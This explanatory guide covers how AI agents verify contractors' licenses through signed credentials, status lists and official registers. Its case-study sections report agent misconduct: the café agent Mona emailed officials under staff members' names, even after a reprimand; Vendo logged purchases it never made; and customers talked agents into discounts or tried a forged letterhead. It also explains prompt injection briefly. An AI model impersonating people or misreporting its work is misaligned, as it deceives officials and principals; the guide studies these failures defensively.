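# How AI Agents Should Verify Counterparties' Credentials and Licenses

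## What an agent must establish before it deals with a stranger

Credential verification means checking the evidence a person or business offers of its identity, legal status or competence. A bank does it before opening a company's account, and a homeowner may do it before letting a builder remove a wall. AI agents now have to do it too. These programs, built on language models, can search the web, write messages, make phone calls and spend money on a user's behalf, and some already buy, contract and hire. Most of the people and firms they deal with in this way are strangers, so an agent has little information beyond what they send and what it can look up.

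### The parties and their papers

A homeowner in California might ask an AI agent to find a contractor, agree a price and book the replacement of an electrical panel. The panel is the metal cabinet of circuit breakers through which a house gets its power, and bad work on it can start a fire. The homeowner is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Each contractor who bids is a counterparty, the person, business or agent on the other side of a deal.

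One bidder sends the homeowner's agent a copy of a state contractor's license. The license is a credential, which is a statement by an issuer about a subject that someone offers as a reason to trust that subject. The issuer here is the State of California, through its Contractors State License Board. The bidder is the holder, who presents the credential, and the agent is the verifier, who relies on it. The holder and the subject are usually the same party, but a bidder can present a license that the state issued to a cousin.

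People use "registered", "licensed", "certified" and "accredited" almost interchangeably, and advertisers encourage them to. The differences matter a good deal to a verifier.

Registration is an entry on a list that an authority keeps. Two friends who open a bakery can add their company to the state's register by filing a form and paying a fee, without any official checking the quality of their bread. A license is a public authority's permission to do a specific kind of work in a specific place, so a Chicago taxi license doesn't allow a driver to pick up fares in Boston.

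Certification is a body's statement that a person, product or organisation met a stated standard. For example, an organic label on a bag of carrots means that a certifier has inspected the farm against published rules. Accreditation is a higher body's recognition that a certifier is competent to certify within a stated field. The US Department of Agriculture accredits the organisations that certify organic farms, but this accreditation doesn't give them authority to certify the safety of car seats.

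### Six questions about one bid

Before the homeowner's agent accepts the bid, it has six things to find out.

1. Is the credential authentic and in force? The bidder may have edited the image, or the state may have suspended a perfectly genuine license last month. Hiring platforms do not always settle this for their users. HomeAdvisor, which lists American tradespeople, warns on a contractor's profile that statements about licenses "are self-reported", that licenses can expire or be cancelled, and that homeowners should always check for themselves.

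2. Was the issuer entitled to make the claim? Anyone can print a certificate. A trade school may truthfully attest that the bidder passed its course, and it still has no power to permit anyone to do electrical work in California.

3. Which business does the credential describe, and who is behind it? A bidder can copy a license number from a firm with a similar name. Or the firm may be real and the license its own, while the person who controls it is someone the homeowner would never knowingly hire.

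4. Does it cover this job? Every credential has a scope, meaning the acts, places, persons, dates and limits to which it applies.

5. Does it predict good work? A license records that its holder met the state's requirements at some point. Whether people with licenses wire panels better than people without them is an empirical matter, and the wording of the license cannot decide it.

6. May the agent on the other side bind anyone? The bid may itself come from software. If that software agrees to a price and a date, somebody has to be under an obligation to turn up.

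Answering one of these questions rarely helps answer another. A digital signature can establish authenticity beyond reasonable doubt, but the homeowner may still know nothing about the bidder's workmanship. A contractor with fifteen years of happy customers may have let their license lapse.

Suppose the bidder for an electrical job has a license in class C-7, low voltage systems. The agent has found the number in the state's register and confirmed that the license is current and that the business name and address match the bid. The state is the right body to license contractors, and nothing the bidder sent is false. Before booking, the agent must still establish whether a low voltage license covers this particular job.

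The agent can make two kinds of error here. False acceptance means dealing with a party it should have rejected, which could let the wrong person work on a live panel. False refusal means rejecting a party it should have accepted, which could lose the homeowner the best bid of the week. The document is authentic, so checking its authenticity further will not show which error the agent is at risk of making.

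### Andon Market

Agents already make hiring decisions of this sort. In the best-documented case, Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents handle real work, leased a shop on Union Street in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month. It put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions to turn a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on April 10, 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, Luna found contractors and painters, advertised for shop workers and interviewed the candidates. The article does not mention whether Luna looked up any contractor's license.

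The store has not made a profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found that the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September.

One of Luna's attempted hires illustrates the question of scope. It wanted a painter for the storefront and picked one based in Afghanistan. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* suggests, without being sure, that the agent went wrong around the letter A in the location menu on the review site Yelp. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, also describes the attempt, but an AI system wrote that summary from press reports, so it adds little independent support. Nobody had forged anything, and the painter may have been excellent and had all the right papers, but was on the wrong continent for the job.

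According to SFist, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Business Insider that the company helped with signing the lease and that Luna "sometimes struggled" with legal matters such as permits. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, states that Andon Labs obtained all the necessary permits itself before it gave Luna the budget. It is unclear from these accounts how much Luna attempted, but in both, people stepped in when the shop needed official permission.

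Andon Labs' second venture of this kind, a café in Stockholm run by an agent named Mona, had similar difficulties. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed its own sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, according to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after a reprimand it did so again under a different colleague's name. The officials who received those emails faced a credential problem, because the messages appeared to come from real employees of a real company but came from an agent.

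People who deal with Luna face their own version of the six questions. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Melissa Ayr, a local artist, negotiated directly with Luna over which of her pieces the shop would display and on what terms. The other party to that deal is hard to identify, because Luna told Sherwood News that "I own and operate Andon Market," but Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the staff. News reports also differ on who owns Andon Labs. Axios, in a passage it attributes to the shop's lead worker, calls it an arm of Anthropic, whereas the Bloomberg report describes a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator that had earlier partnered with Anthropic. An artist's agent relying on the Axios account would have sought payment from the wrong company.

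Andon Labs makes its money by testing AI systems, and it steps in when the experiment goes wrong. In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after the lab told it to search its memory for an attendance policy it had written months earlier and lost track of. Lab staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A homeowner's agent could lose track of a sound rule about licenses in the same way, and there might be no lab overseeing it.

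Hiring by agents extends beyond one company's shops. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents search profiles of people by skill, location and price, post tasks, and pay when the work is done. By the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people have signed up, but agents may have hired far fewer.

### How an agent differs from a human buyer

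Luna deals with new counterparties far more often than a homeowner, who might replace an electrical panel once in twenty years. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own voice from the shop's thirteenth day, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. That week's decisions included orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and consignment deals for art. The post is as much an advertisement as a record, and the SFGate reporter had the opposite impression, that people still had to rubber-stamp whatever Luna decided. But even at a much lower rate, an agent would meet more new counterparties in a month than most households meet in years, and a bad rule for judging them would lead it to repeat the same error each time.

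Handling many requests at once also makes it harder to keep accurate records. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent purchase requests to Vendo, another Andon Labs agent. With dozens of requests open at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and noted that it had procured items when it had not. An agent could make the same mistake in a hiring file by writing "license checked" when nobody had looked up the license.

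Agents sometimes act too quickly. Luna invited 20 applicants to phone interviews and made some offers "after like three minutes", Petersson told Good Morning America; The Next Web reports that the calls lasted five to 15 minutes. Few employers could verify a work history in that time, but software could query a state register for every bidder on a job, even at ten o'clock at night. Most homeowners will never check that thoroughly. An agent's speed is useful if it uses some of the time it saves to check credentials.

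The most important difference between an agent and a person is probably how they read. A language model takes in the homeowner's instructions, the register's entry and the bidder's brochure as text, often in one stream. People separate a salesman's pitch from their own family's wishes without trying, but a model has to work out from the words and their position who they came from and how much weight they deserve. A counterparty can write with that in mind. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for the hostile form of this, in which a stranger plants text to steer the model.

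Persuasion alone has sometimes been enough to sway an agent. Anthropic reported that in Project Vend, an earlier shop it ran with Andon Labs in its office, customers on Slack talked the agent into issuing many discount codes, and it gave away a tungsten cube for free. A later phase with a better model and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks, but The Next Web notes that Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and imposters. A customer who tried to bargain with Luna over a $75 hoodie failed, according to Axios, but Felix Johnson, the store lead, negotiated his hourly wage up from $21 to $24.

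The Fortune journalists also tried a forged credential. One editor had Claude write a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and instructed Vendo to treat a request as officially sanctioned. Vendo refused, but that doesn't prove it could spot a fake. The journalists had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, and Petersson commented afterwards on how hard it should be to get illegal goods from an AI. Vendo may have refused because of the goods, in which case a forged letter supporting a lawful purchase might have been more successful.

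The C-7 bidder could mislead the homeowner's agent without forging anything. It could begin its cover note with "state-licensed, electrical systems" and defend almost every word, and the agent would read that description just before opening the license.

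## Whether a signed credential is authentic and still in force

Anyone with a photo editor can change the name or expiry date on an image of a contractor's license, and a language model that reads the image cannot reliably detect the change. A verifiable credential, by contrast, is a short file that the issuer signs digitally, so ordinary software can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since.

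### What the issuer signs

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, defines a common format for these files in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024). W3C made the format final in May 2025 as one of seven related standards, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), another of the seven, includes a sample employee card in this format. A contractor's license would use the same fields. The table adds an expiry date and a signature, which the sample leaves out.

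| Field | What it contains | In a contractor's license |
|---|---|---|
| `@context` | Links to definitions of the terms in the file | The meaning of terms such as "classification" |
| `id` | An identifier for this credential | A web address or serial number |
| `type` | The kind of credential | Contractor's license |
| `issuer` | An identifier for the party making the statement | The state licensing board |
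| `validFrom`, `validUntil` | Start and end dates | Issue and expiry dates |
| `credentialStatus` | Where to look up a later withdrawal | The board's lists of revoked and suspended licenses |
| `credentialSubject` | The subject's identifier and the claims about it | Business name, license number, class |
| `proof` | The signature, and which key made it | The board's signature |

To sign a credential, the issuer uses two mathematically linked large numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. The issuer's software runs the whole file except the signature through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits long. The software then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature.

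The verifier's software recomputes the fingerprint from the file it received, then tests it against the signature and the public key. For practical purposes, the test succeeds only if someone with the private key signed this exact text. If a bidder changes the expiry year from 2026 to 2028, the fingerprint no longer matches the one that was signed, and the test fails.

The signature covers every field in the file, so a bidder can't attach the clean status entry from one license to the claims in another. It doesn't cover anything outside the file, so if a signed low voltage license arrives with a cover note that begins "state-licensed, electrical systems", the signature doesn't make the note any more trustworthy.

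A language model can't perform this test by reading the file, so the agent has to run a program on the file and keep the output as its record.

### Finding the issuer's key

The verifier needs the issuer's public key, which it can get in several ways. The issuer field in the sample card contains a decentralised identifier, a string that software can look up to find a file of the issuer's current keys. In one common type, the string includes a web domain, and the file is stored on that domain's server. Other systems attach a certificate like those secure websites use, in which a certificate company vouches that the key belongs to the named party.

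A forger can use any of these methods too. They could register a domain that resembles the California board's, publish a key there, and sign themselves a license. The agent's software would follow the identifier to the forger's domain, fetch the forger's key, and correctly report that the signature is valid. The agent therefore has to get the board's real identifier from a source other than the bid, such as a list of recognised issuers.

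### One presentation, step by step

A copied file has the same signature as the original, so a valid signature doesn't show that the bidder is the contractor the license describes. To find that out, the agent has to exchange messages with the bidder. *OpenID for Verifiable Presentations 1.0* (Terbu, Lodderstedt and colleagues, 2025) specifies a way to do this that works with W3C credentials and other formats, including the one for mobile driving licenses. The holder keeps credentials in a wallet, which is an app or online service that also manages the holder's private key.

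If the California board issued its licenses in this form, the homeowner's agent would check a bidder's license through the following exchange.

1. The agent sends the bidder's wallet a request that names the type of credential and the claims it needs, such as the license number, class and expiry date. The wallet finds a matching credential and asks the contractor for consent before it sends anything. A specific request makes it harder for the bidder to substitute a more flattering document, such as a training certificate.

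2. The request contains a nonce, a random number that the agent's software creates for this exchange alone. A reference design by Terbu and colleagues uses at least 16 random bytes, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. The nonce stops replay, in which a fraudster records a genuine presentation and sends it again later, because the recording contains an old number. The number should come from a cryptographic library. A language model's idea of a random number may be easy to guess.

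3. The wallet signs the nonce, together with the agent's identifier, using the holder's private key. The board wrote the matching public key into the license when it issued it, so a thief who has copied only the license file can't produce this signature. Terbu and colleagues call the link between a credential and its rightful holder "holder binding". Including the agent's identifier stops a dishonest customer from passing on a presentation that the contractor made to them.

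4. The agent's software checks the board's signature on the license and the holder's signature on the reply. The first check exposes a forged or edited license. The second confirms that the reply answers this request and came from the holder's key.

5. The software compares the license's dates with today's. This catches a genuine license that has expired, and requires nothing more than an accurate clock.

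6. The software looks up the license's current status, which catches a license that the board withdrew before its expiry date.

If a presentation fails a check, the verifier must discard it. The protocol lets each verifier decide whether to look up the credential's status, so an agent's developer has to require that step.

Some credentials include no holder's key for a verifier to test. Terbu and colleagues give cinema tickets and diplomas as examples, and warn that a verifier who accepts such a credential accepts the risk that it is a copy. A fraudster could pose as a customer, ask a licensed electrician for proof, and send that proof to a homeowner's agent as their own. Other evidence can sometimes help link a credential to the person presenting it. A mobile driving license includes a portrait, and a verifier can match the name and birth date on a diploma against a second credential. But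 an agent that exchanges only text messages with a bidder can't compare the portrait with the bidder's face.

Another attack can get past all six steps. An unlicensed fraudster starts a bid, receives the agent's request and forwards it to a real electrician on a pretext such as signing up for a trade discount. When the electrician approves it, their wallet replies directly to the agent's server with a genuine license, a valid signature and the right nonce, and the agent attaches the license to the fraudster's bid.

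Terbu and colleagues call this session fixation. To prevent it, they have the verifier send the electrician's browser a fresh secret code, which the fraudster never receives, and release the result only to a session that has the code. But this doesn't work when the request starts on one device and the wallet is on another, which will probably be the usual arrangement when an agent on a server deals with a contractor who has a phone.

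A partial defence is to include the deal's details in the request. *Types of binding*, a page from Germany's developer guide for the EU's identity wallet, describes how a wallet can ask the user to approve a specific transaction, such as a €50 payment, and sign a hash of its details along with the credential. An electrician shown "bid of $3,200 to replace a panel on Elm Street" could notice that they had made no such bid, but only if they read the screen before approving.

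### Showing only part of a license

A license may contain details that a customer doesn't need to see, such as the contractor's home address. The holder can't simply delete them, because any change invalidates the issuer's signature. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) describes a solution, usually known as SD-JWT. A JSON Web Token is a compact signed file in JSON, a common text format for data.

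The issuer hashes each claim that the holder may want to hide together with a random string, called a salt. It signs a file containing the hashes in place of the claims, and gives the holder the claims and salts separately. To reveal the license class, the wallet sends that claim with its salt. The verifier hashes them together and checks that the result is among the signed hashes.

Without the salts, a verifier could uncover hidden claims by guessing. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so a computer could hash them all almost instantly and see which one matched.

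This method creates a new way to mislead an agent. If the board let holders hide the license class, the low voltage bidder could reveal its name, license number and expiry date but not the class. Every signature would still be valid, so an agent that checked only signatures would learn that the bidder had a contractor's license and might rely on the cover note for the class.

The agent should therefore ask for every claim that its decision depends on, and treat a missing claim as a failed check. Terbu and colleagues forbid verifiers from relying on the wallet to enforce their request, because verifiers don't control the wallet. The agent should also check that the status entry is present. Longley and colleagues urge issuers to let holders hide this entry in cases such as proving their age, but a verifier that needs the current status can insist on seeing it.

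### Reading a status list

The issuer fixes a credential's dates when it signs, so they can't reflect a later suspension. Longley and colleagues solve this with a list that the issuer publishes and keeps up to date. The list is a long row of bits, with one position for each credential. A 0 means the credential is still in force, and a 1 means the issuer has withdrawn it.

The default list has 131,072 positions of one bit each, or 16,384 bytes in total. Most of the bits are 0, and long runs of identical bits compress well, so a list with only a handful of revocations shrinks to a few hundred bytes. An agent could easily download a list for every bidder.

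The sample employee card gives the address of a revocation list and the index 94567. The verifier's software downloads the list, checks the list's signature, unpacks the list and counts bits from the left, starting at zero. Since 94,567 = 8 × 11,820 + 7, the software skips 11,820 bytes and reads the last bit of the next one. If it counted from the wrong end of that byte, it would read position 94,560, which belongs to a different credential. Longley and colleagues warn that such mistakes can make a revoked credential look valid.

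The card also has an entry at position 23452 in a second list, for suspensions. Revocation is permanent, whereas the issuer can lift a suspension by changing the bit back to 0. An agent has to read both lists, because a suspended license can still have a 0 in the revocation list. It should also respond differently to a suspension than to a revocation. A contractor suspended for a lapsed insurance policy might regain good standing before the job starts, so the agent could check again later.

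Even a revocation doesn't always mean that the contractor has lost the license. If a thief stole the board's signing key, the board might revoke every credential signed with that key while the licenses remained in force. Longley and colleagues make this point about university degrees. An agent that rejected the contractor at once would be making a false refusal. It could instead ask for a replacement credential.

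Verifiers are supposed to cache status lists, which means reusing a downloaded copy, and that copy can be out of date. Suppose the board suspends a license at 9:05 on Monday morning and publishes the new list at noon. An agent that downloaded the old list at 11:55 and keeps its copies for 24 hours will keep accepting the license until 11:55 on Tuesday, almost 27 hours after the suspension. In general, the delay can be as long as the time the issuer takes to publish a change plus the time the agent keeps its copy.

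An issuer can state how often verifiers should refresh the list and when a list expires, but Longley and colleagues recommend no particular period because the right one depends on the kind of credential. An agent can shorten its own part of the delay by downloading a fresh list just before it pays a deposit and again on the morning of the job, but it cannot shorten the board's part.

An agent could also accept a suspended license in two other ways. First, the holder may supply a signed copy of the list along with the credential, and a suspended contractor could send one that predates the suspension. The agent can ignore that copy and download its own. Second, the download may fail. The standard requires the software to report an error when this happens, but an agent instructed to finish a booking might continue even though the license's status is unknown.

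### What a successful check proves

If every check succeeds, the agent knows that someone with the issuer's private key signed this exact text, that today falls within the credential's dates, and that the credential's bits were 0 in the lists it read. It also knows that whoever answered the request could use the holder's private key.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a credential's text is true. If a clerk at a licensing board enters the wrong license class, the board's software will sign it, and the signature will be valid. A thief who has stolen the board's key can sign anything until the board finds out.

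The agent also does not know who was holding the phone. If a licensed electrician lends an unlocked phone to a cousin, the cousin can present the credential and will pass every check. A wallet that requires a fingerprint before signing makes this harder, but the electrician can still approve the request and then send the cousin to do the work. None of these checks shows whether the C-7 license covers work on the panel.

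### Whether status checks reveal who is dealing with whom

Privacy advocates reasonably object to online status checks because, if each credential had its own status page, the issuer's server could record every lookup, including its time and the network address it came from. Longley and colleagues give the example of someone showing a driver's license at a bar, where the lookup would reveal the visit to the licensing authority. Similarly, a contractors' board could learn which households were about to hire an electrician, and a trade regulator could see which suppliers a company was vetting.

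This has happened with the older Online Certificate Status Protocol, which lets software check whether a website's certificate is still good. *Token Status List* (2024), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft for a similar system, explains that each query leaks the website's name to a third party.

The main way to limit what the issuer learns from a status check is to use a shared list. An agent that downloads a list of 131,072 entries reveals only that it is interested in one of them. Caching the list reduces the number of downloads, and fetching it through an intermediary hides the agent's address from the issuer. The holder can also supply the list, so that the agent doesn't contact the issuer at all. But cached and supplied copies are older, so a suspended license can continue to pass for longer.

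These measures work well against an issuer that would otherwise collect data by accident, but much less well against one that wants to track people. As Longley and colleagues acknowledge, such an issuer could create a separate list for each credential, and a dishonest verifier could tell the issuer what it had seen. A shared list also hides each holder less well when the issuer has few credentials in circulation, because most of the positions in the list are then empty.

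Verifiers can also track holders without the issuer's help. If two customers compare the SD-JWT credentials they were shown, they can recognise the same credential from its signature or the holder's public key, even if the holder hid the name. Terbu and colleagues suggest that wallets hold several copies of a credential, each with a different signature and key, and use each copy once.

For a contractor's license, the objection seems less serious than it is for proof of age. Contractors give customers their license numbers anyway, and a status entry adds little to what the number already reveals. The homeowner has more to lose, because their plans are private. An agent can protect those plans by using shared lists and an intermediary, which let it download a fresh list before committing any money without revealing to the board which contractor the homeowner is considering.

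### Adoption in late 2026

Most of the technical groundwork is recent. The W3C standards became final in May 2025, the OpenID protocol in July and SD-JWT in November. Governments have been slower to issue credentials that use them.

The largest public project is the EU's digital identity wallet, an app that will let residents and businesses store official documents and present them to others. Every member country was supposed to offer one by December 24, 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September. In early December, Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

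The two accounts don't quite agree. Ozols may have discounted the early launches because the European Commission is still working out how to certify wallets. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn that the privacy safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

A contracting firm might have more use for the proposed European Business Wallet, which companies would use to deal with each other and with public authorities. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its position in June 2026. Telecompaper's *European Council adopts position on business wallet proposal* reports that the Council hoped to reach a political agreement with the European Parliament by the end of the year. The Council also wants a higher threshold for authorising wallet providers, for cybersecurity reasons, according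 to *Rada EÚ prijala rokovaciu pozíciu k téme obchodných peňaženiek* (2026), a report by the Slovak site Teraz.sk. Even if the agreement comes on time, the wallets will still have to be built before companies can use them.

Neither project guarantees that an agent can check an electrician's license this way. Daily Baltic lists identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records as documents for the identity wallet, but does not mention trade or professional licenses. A wallet can present only what an issuer has signed, so much depends on whether licensing boards decide to take part. Until they do, a bidder will probably send the homeowner's agent a license number and a photograph.

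## Looking a license up in the register that issued it

A license number or a photograph of a license has no signature that software can test, so the homeowner's agent has to ask the board that issued the license. Health insurers call this primary-source verification. GCHP, an American health plan, defines it as checking a credential "directly from the entity" that issued it, such as a state licensing board. Searching the board's website or phoning its office counts, but a certificate that the bidder emails doesn't, even if it is genuine.

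### How health plans check a doctor

Health care has unusually detailed rules for checking licenses, because a health plan that sends patients to an unlicensed surgeon can do them great harm. *Provider Network Credentialing Standards* (2026), the policy of California's Aspire Health Plan, specifies where staff must get each fact about a doctor before the plan accepts them.

| Fact | Where the plan gets it | Is the doctor's own copy enough? |
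|---|---|---|
| State license | The licensing board, online, by phone or by mail | No |
| Permission to prescribe controlled drugs | A photocopy of the federal certificate | Yes |
| Medical school | The school, or a recognised national file | Only as a sealed transcript |
| Specialty certification | The specialty board, or a recognised national file | No |
| Last five years of work | The application or CV | Yes |
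| Last seven years of malpractice settlements | The insurer, or a national data bank | No |
| Current malpractice insurance | The insurer, or a copy of the certificate | Yes |
| Sanctions by state boards and government health programs | The boards and official lists | No |

A forged license shouldn't get past this policy, because staff never rely on the doctor's copy. But a forged prescribing certificate might, because the date and initials that staff must add to the photocopy prove only that somebody looked at it.

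The policy also allows some second-hand checking. If the state board has already confirmed a doctor's degree with the medical school, Aspire can rely on the board, but it needs evidence that the board does this, such as a dated screenshot of the board's statement. An agent could apply the same rule to a "license verified" badge on a hiring platform, relying on the badge only if it knows what the platform checked and when.

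Even a fact from the right source goes out of date. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit that accredits health plans, limits how old a check can be when a plan makes its decision. According to ProviderTrust's *What Payers Really Need to Know About*, the 2025 standards cut the limit from 180 days to 120 for accredited organisations, which handle the whole process, and from 120 days to 90 for certified organisations, which verify facts on behalf of others. An accredited plan that looks up a license on March 1 now has until June 29 to decide before it must look again.

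NCQA (2024) explained that the old limits dated from when staff gathered records by hand, and that "credentials are dynamic in nature". MedCity News reports that NCQA first proposed a 60-day limit for the certified organisations, then chose 90 days to phase the change in.

After a plan accepts a doctor, it has to keep checking. NCQA's *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2025 CR-PN Standards and Guidelines* (2026) normally requires plans to review sanctions, license limits and expiry dates at least every 30 days. Plans must also look for adverse events at least monthly, instead of every six months as before. In March 2026, NCQA's *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2026 CR-PN Standards and Guidelines* (2026) extended license monitoring to every state where a doctor practises, even if none of the plan's members see the doctor there.

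A homeowner's agent can do most of this when checking an electrician, but it doesn't need the 120 days. A lookup takes seconds, so the agent can repeat it before paying the deposit and again before the work starts, as it would with a status list.

### Looking up the bidder's number

Suppose the bidder's email contains a license number and a link labelled "verify our license here". The agent should ignore the link, because a fraudster could have built the page it opens, and get the register's address from a source independent of the bidder. *Contractors State License Board (CSLB)*, a page on California's state portal, offers a license lookup and lists the size of the board's register as about 290,000 contractors in 44 classes. A developer who expects many jobs of this kind could store the addresses of official registers in advance.

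The search page, CSLB's *Check a Contractor License or Home Improvement Salesperson (HIS) Registration*, accepts a license number, a business name or the name of a person on the license. The number is best because it leads to a single record. License numbers have at most eight digits and no letters, so a bidder who sends "C7-10428" has made a mistake or invented the number. A home improvement salesperson's registration has its own number and a separate search, and it isn't a contractor's license.

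The agent compares the bid with the firm's name, address, phone number and legal form in the record. A match doesn't prove that the bidder is the licensed firm, since anyone can copy a license number and an address from the side of a van. The agent can check by calling the phone number in the record, not the one in the bid, and asking whether the firm made the offer. Montecito Bank's checklist for people hiring contractors also suggests asking to see the contractor's pocket license and a photo ID, which the homeowner would have to do at the door.

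Next the agent should read the license's status and the rest of the record. CSLB's June 2026 record for one electrician lists a C-10 (electrical) license that is "current and active" and expires on August 31, 2027. CSLB's glossary defines active status as "licensed and able to perform work". But just below the status, the record links to complaint disclosure information, which an agent would miss if it stopped reading at "active".

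The link doesn't prove that the electrician did anything wrong. According to CSLB's *Dealing With a Complaint*, the board discloses a complaint if it leads to a citation or a referral for formal charges. It also discloses a complaint still under investigation if staff find a probable violation that threatens the public and is serious enough for suspension, revocation or prosecution. Some disclosed complaints are therefore unproven, and the board labels them as allegations. The agent should open the link and tell the homeowner what the complaint is about.

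A record without such a link doesn't prove a clean history either. Under California's *Business and Professions Code*, the board stops disclosing a citation after five years. If formal charges led to a suspension, it stops disclosing them seven years after the case settles. A citation can also appear on another firm's record if the person whose experience qualifies that firm for its license is also on the cited firm's staff list. An agent that finds a complaint should check which firm it concerns.

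The electrician's record also lists a $25,000 bond, which is a surety company's promise to pay certain claims against the contractor up to that amount. It shows an exemption from workers' compensation insurance, based only on the contractor's own certification that they had no employees. If the bid promises a crew of three, the agent can ask about the contradiction.

A bond doesn't show that a contractor's license is in force. CSLB's *Contractor's License Detail for License # 986564* shows a license that expired in September 2021 and is "not able to contract at this time". The record still lists a $25,000 bond with an effective date in January 2023, so an agent that checked only for a bond would miss that the license had expired.

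Finally, the agent's software saves the page, its address, the number it searched for and the time. The language model shouldn't do this, because it could record a lookup that never happened. NCQA uses falsified verification dates as an example of fraud and misconduct. Under NCQA's *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2026 HPA Standards and Guidelines* (2026), a health plan that falsifies documents risks losing its accreditation immediately, and a second offence makes the loss permanent.

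### Look-alike registers

A search engine can lead an agent to the wrong site even if the bidder sends no link. *CSLB License Search* has the board's name in its title and repeats the board's welcome text, but its web domain is unrelated to the state. *Credentialing Accreditation FAQs* is a copy of an NCQA page on a free hosting service. Pages like these may exist only to attract search traffic, but a fraudster could easily add a search box that returned "current and active" for every license number.

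The wording of a page is weak evidence of who runs it. The copied welcome text mentions 285,000 contractors in 45 classes, while the state portal mentions 290,000 in 44, but a genuine page could also be out of date. The web address is much better evidence, because California's public bodies use a domain ending that outsiders can't register. The agent's software can therefore reject any other ending. It has to check the end of the domain name because a forger can put the same letters at the beginning.

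Honest sources can also get the address wrong. Montecito Bank's checklist leaves out the part of the board's address that marks it as a California site. A stored list of official addresses avoids both problems, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

### Stale and wrong entries

The agent may be reading an old copy of a genuine record. CSLB's records show the date and time of their data to the second, so software can compare that with the current time and reload the page if necessary.

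Reloading the page doesn't help if the board's records are out of date. According to the disclaimer on CSLB's *Contractor's License Detail for License #*, staff may not yet have entered relevant information "due to workload". The board also discloses only the construction-related court judgments reported to it, and leaves out arbitrations unless the contractor fails to comply with the terms. For an expensive job, the agent could also check CSLB's separate online list of accusations. To verify insurance, it should ask the insurer, the primary source for its own policies.

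A wrong entry can also lead the agent to refuse a qualified bidder. If the record shows an expired insurance policy but the bidder claims to have renewed it last week, the agent doesn't have to reject the bid immediately. It can ask the insurer to confirm the renewal and ask the bidder to have the record corrected.

Unofficial copies of the register add another delay. Prelien's *Disclaimer* warns that a license's status may change between updates of its data and refers users to the board for the current one. SiteVetter, another copy, gives an outdated $500 threshold for jobs that require a license. An agent can use these sites to find candidates, but it should get a license's status from the board.

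### Several records under one name

SiteVetter's list of general building contractors includes two firms in different cities with identical names. One license is active and the other is suspended, but the site labels both "Clear". An agent that searched by name and took the first result could easily pick the wrong firm. If the bid has no license number, the agent should ask for one rather than guess which record belongs to the bidder.

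A license number can also pass from one holder to another. CSLB's *Contractor's License Detail for License # 574974* describes an active license that the board issued in August 1989 and reissued to a family member in June 2025. Such a firm could truthfully advertise a license number dating from 1989, though its current owner might have started last year. The agent should check the reissue date and treat earlier reviews with caution.

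### When the search finds nothing

An empty result does not prove that the bidder has no license. CSLB's site gives an explicit answer in some cases but not others. *Contractor's License Detail for License # 21420* has the message "License Number does not exist." *Contractor's License Detail for License # 88888888* has only the standard disclaimers, with no message and no record.

The page for license number 1091053 is blank in the same way, although the board had issued a higher number, 1131647, by January 2025. A request without a number returns the same blank page. An agent therefore can't tell from a blank page whether the license is missing or the search failed.

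The agent's software should record the result as found, not found or unknown. If the register returns a blank page, the agent can try again, then look up a license it knows exists. If that page is blank too, the problem is with the site or the agent's software, not the bidder. A single mistyped digit can return an explicit "does not exist" for a valid license, so after that result the agent should compare the digits with the bidder's document, search by name and ask the bidder to explain.

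The search page's text includes a notice that the database is down for maintenance, next to instructions for using it. An agent that sees this notice should try the search anyway and, if it fails, try again later. Fields can also be blank. The text of the license reissued in 2025 has nothing after the heading "Classifications", although the license is active. The agent should record the class as unknown and check the page in a browser.

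### Pages closed to software

Some websites keep programs out with puzzles, request limits or terms that forbid automated use. An agent that posed as a person to get in would break the site's rules on the homeowner's behalf, and it usually has better options.

California's CSLB offers its *Master List of California Licensed Contractors* as a free Excel or CSV file. The download page shows the date of the data and a warning that a license's status can change at any time. An agent could use the file to screen 20 bidders and then check only the preferred one on the live site. If the site blocks the agent, it shouldn't accept a screenshot from the bidder, but the homeowner can open the record and send one, or someone can phone the board.

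### Text that tries to instruct the agent

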